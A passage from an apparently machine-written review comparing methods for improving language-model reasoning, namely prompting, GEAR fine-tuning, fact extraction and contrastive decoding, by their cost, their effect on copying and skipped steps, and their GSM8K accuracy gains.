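| Masked fine-tuning | More passes over the training data | Weights and written solutions | Not measured | About 27 → 23 in 300 |
| Contrastive decoding | A second model at every token | All logits from both models | Less overlap in 26,000 chains | 22 → 20 in 100 |

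Prompts are easy to try and to drop if they don't work. Their main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from models that did not plan or restate the question on their own. Reasoning models often do both, so they have less to gain from such prompts.

GEAR has the best evidence for reducing harmful copying, because Fang and colleagues measured copying and accuracy in recent reasoning models with long prompts. It also takes by far the most computation to set up. Eight attempts at each of 3,200 problems, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, could require about 400 million tokens of output for one model. But a developer does this setup only once, and the shorter traces then save computation on every question. Contrastive decoding needs no training but adds computation for every token.

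Extracting the facts first has produced the strongest result for reducing skipped steps, although the sample was unusually favourable. The evidence for contrastive decoding is weaker.

The accuracy gains on word problems are similar in size. Repeating the question raised Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K by 7.0 points without exemplars, and contrastive decoding raised it by 6.5 points with eight exemplars and the best of five penalties. It therefore makes sense to try the longer prompt first for a base model like this one. The two methods might also work together, but none of these studies tested this.
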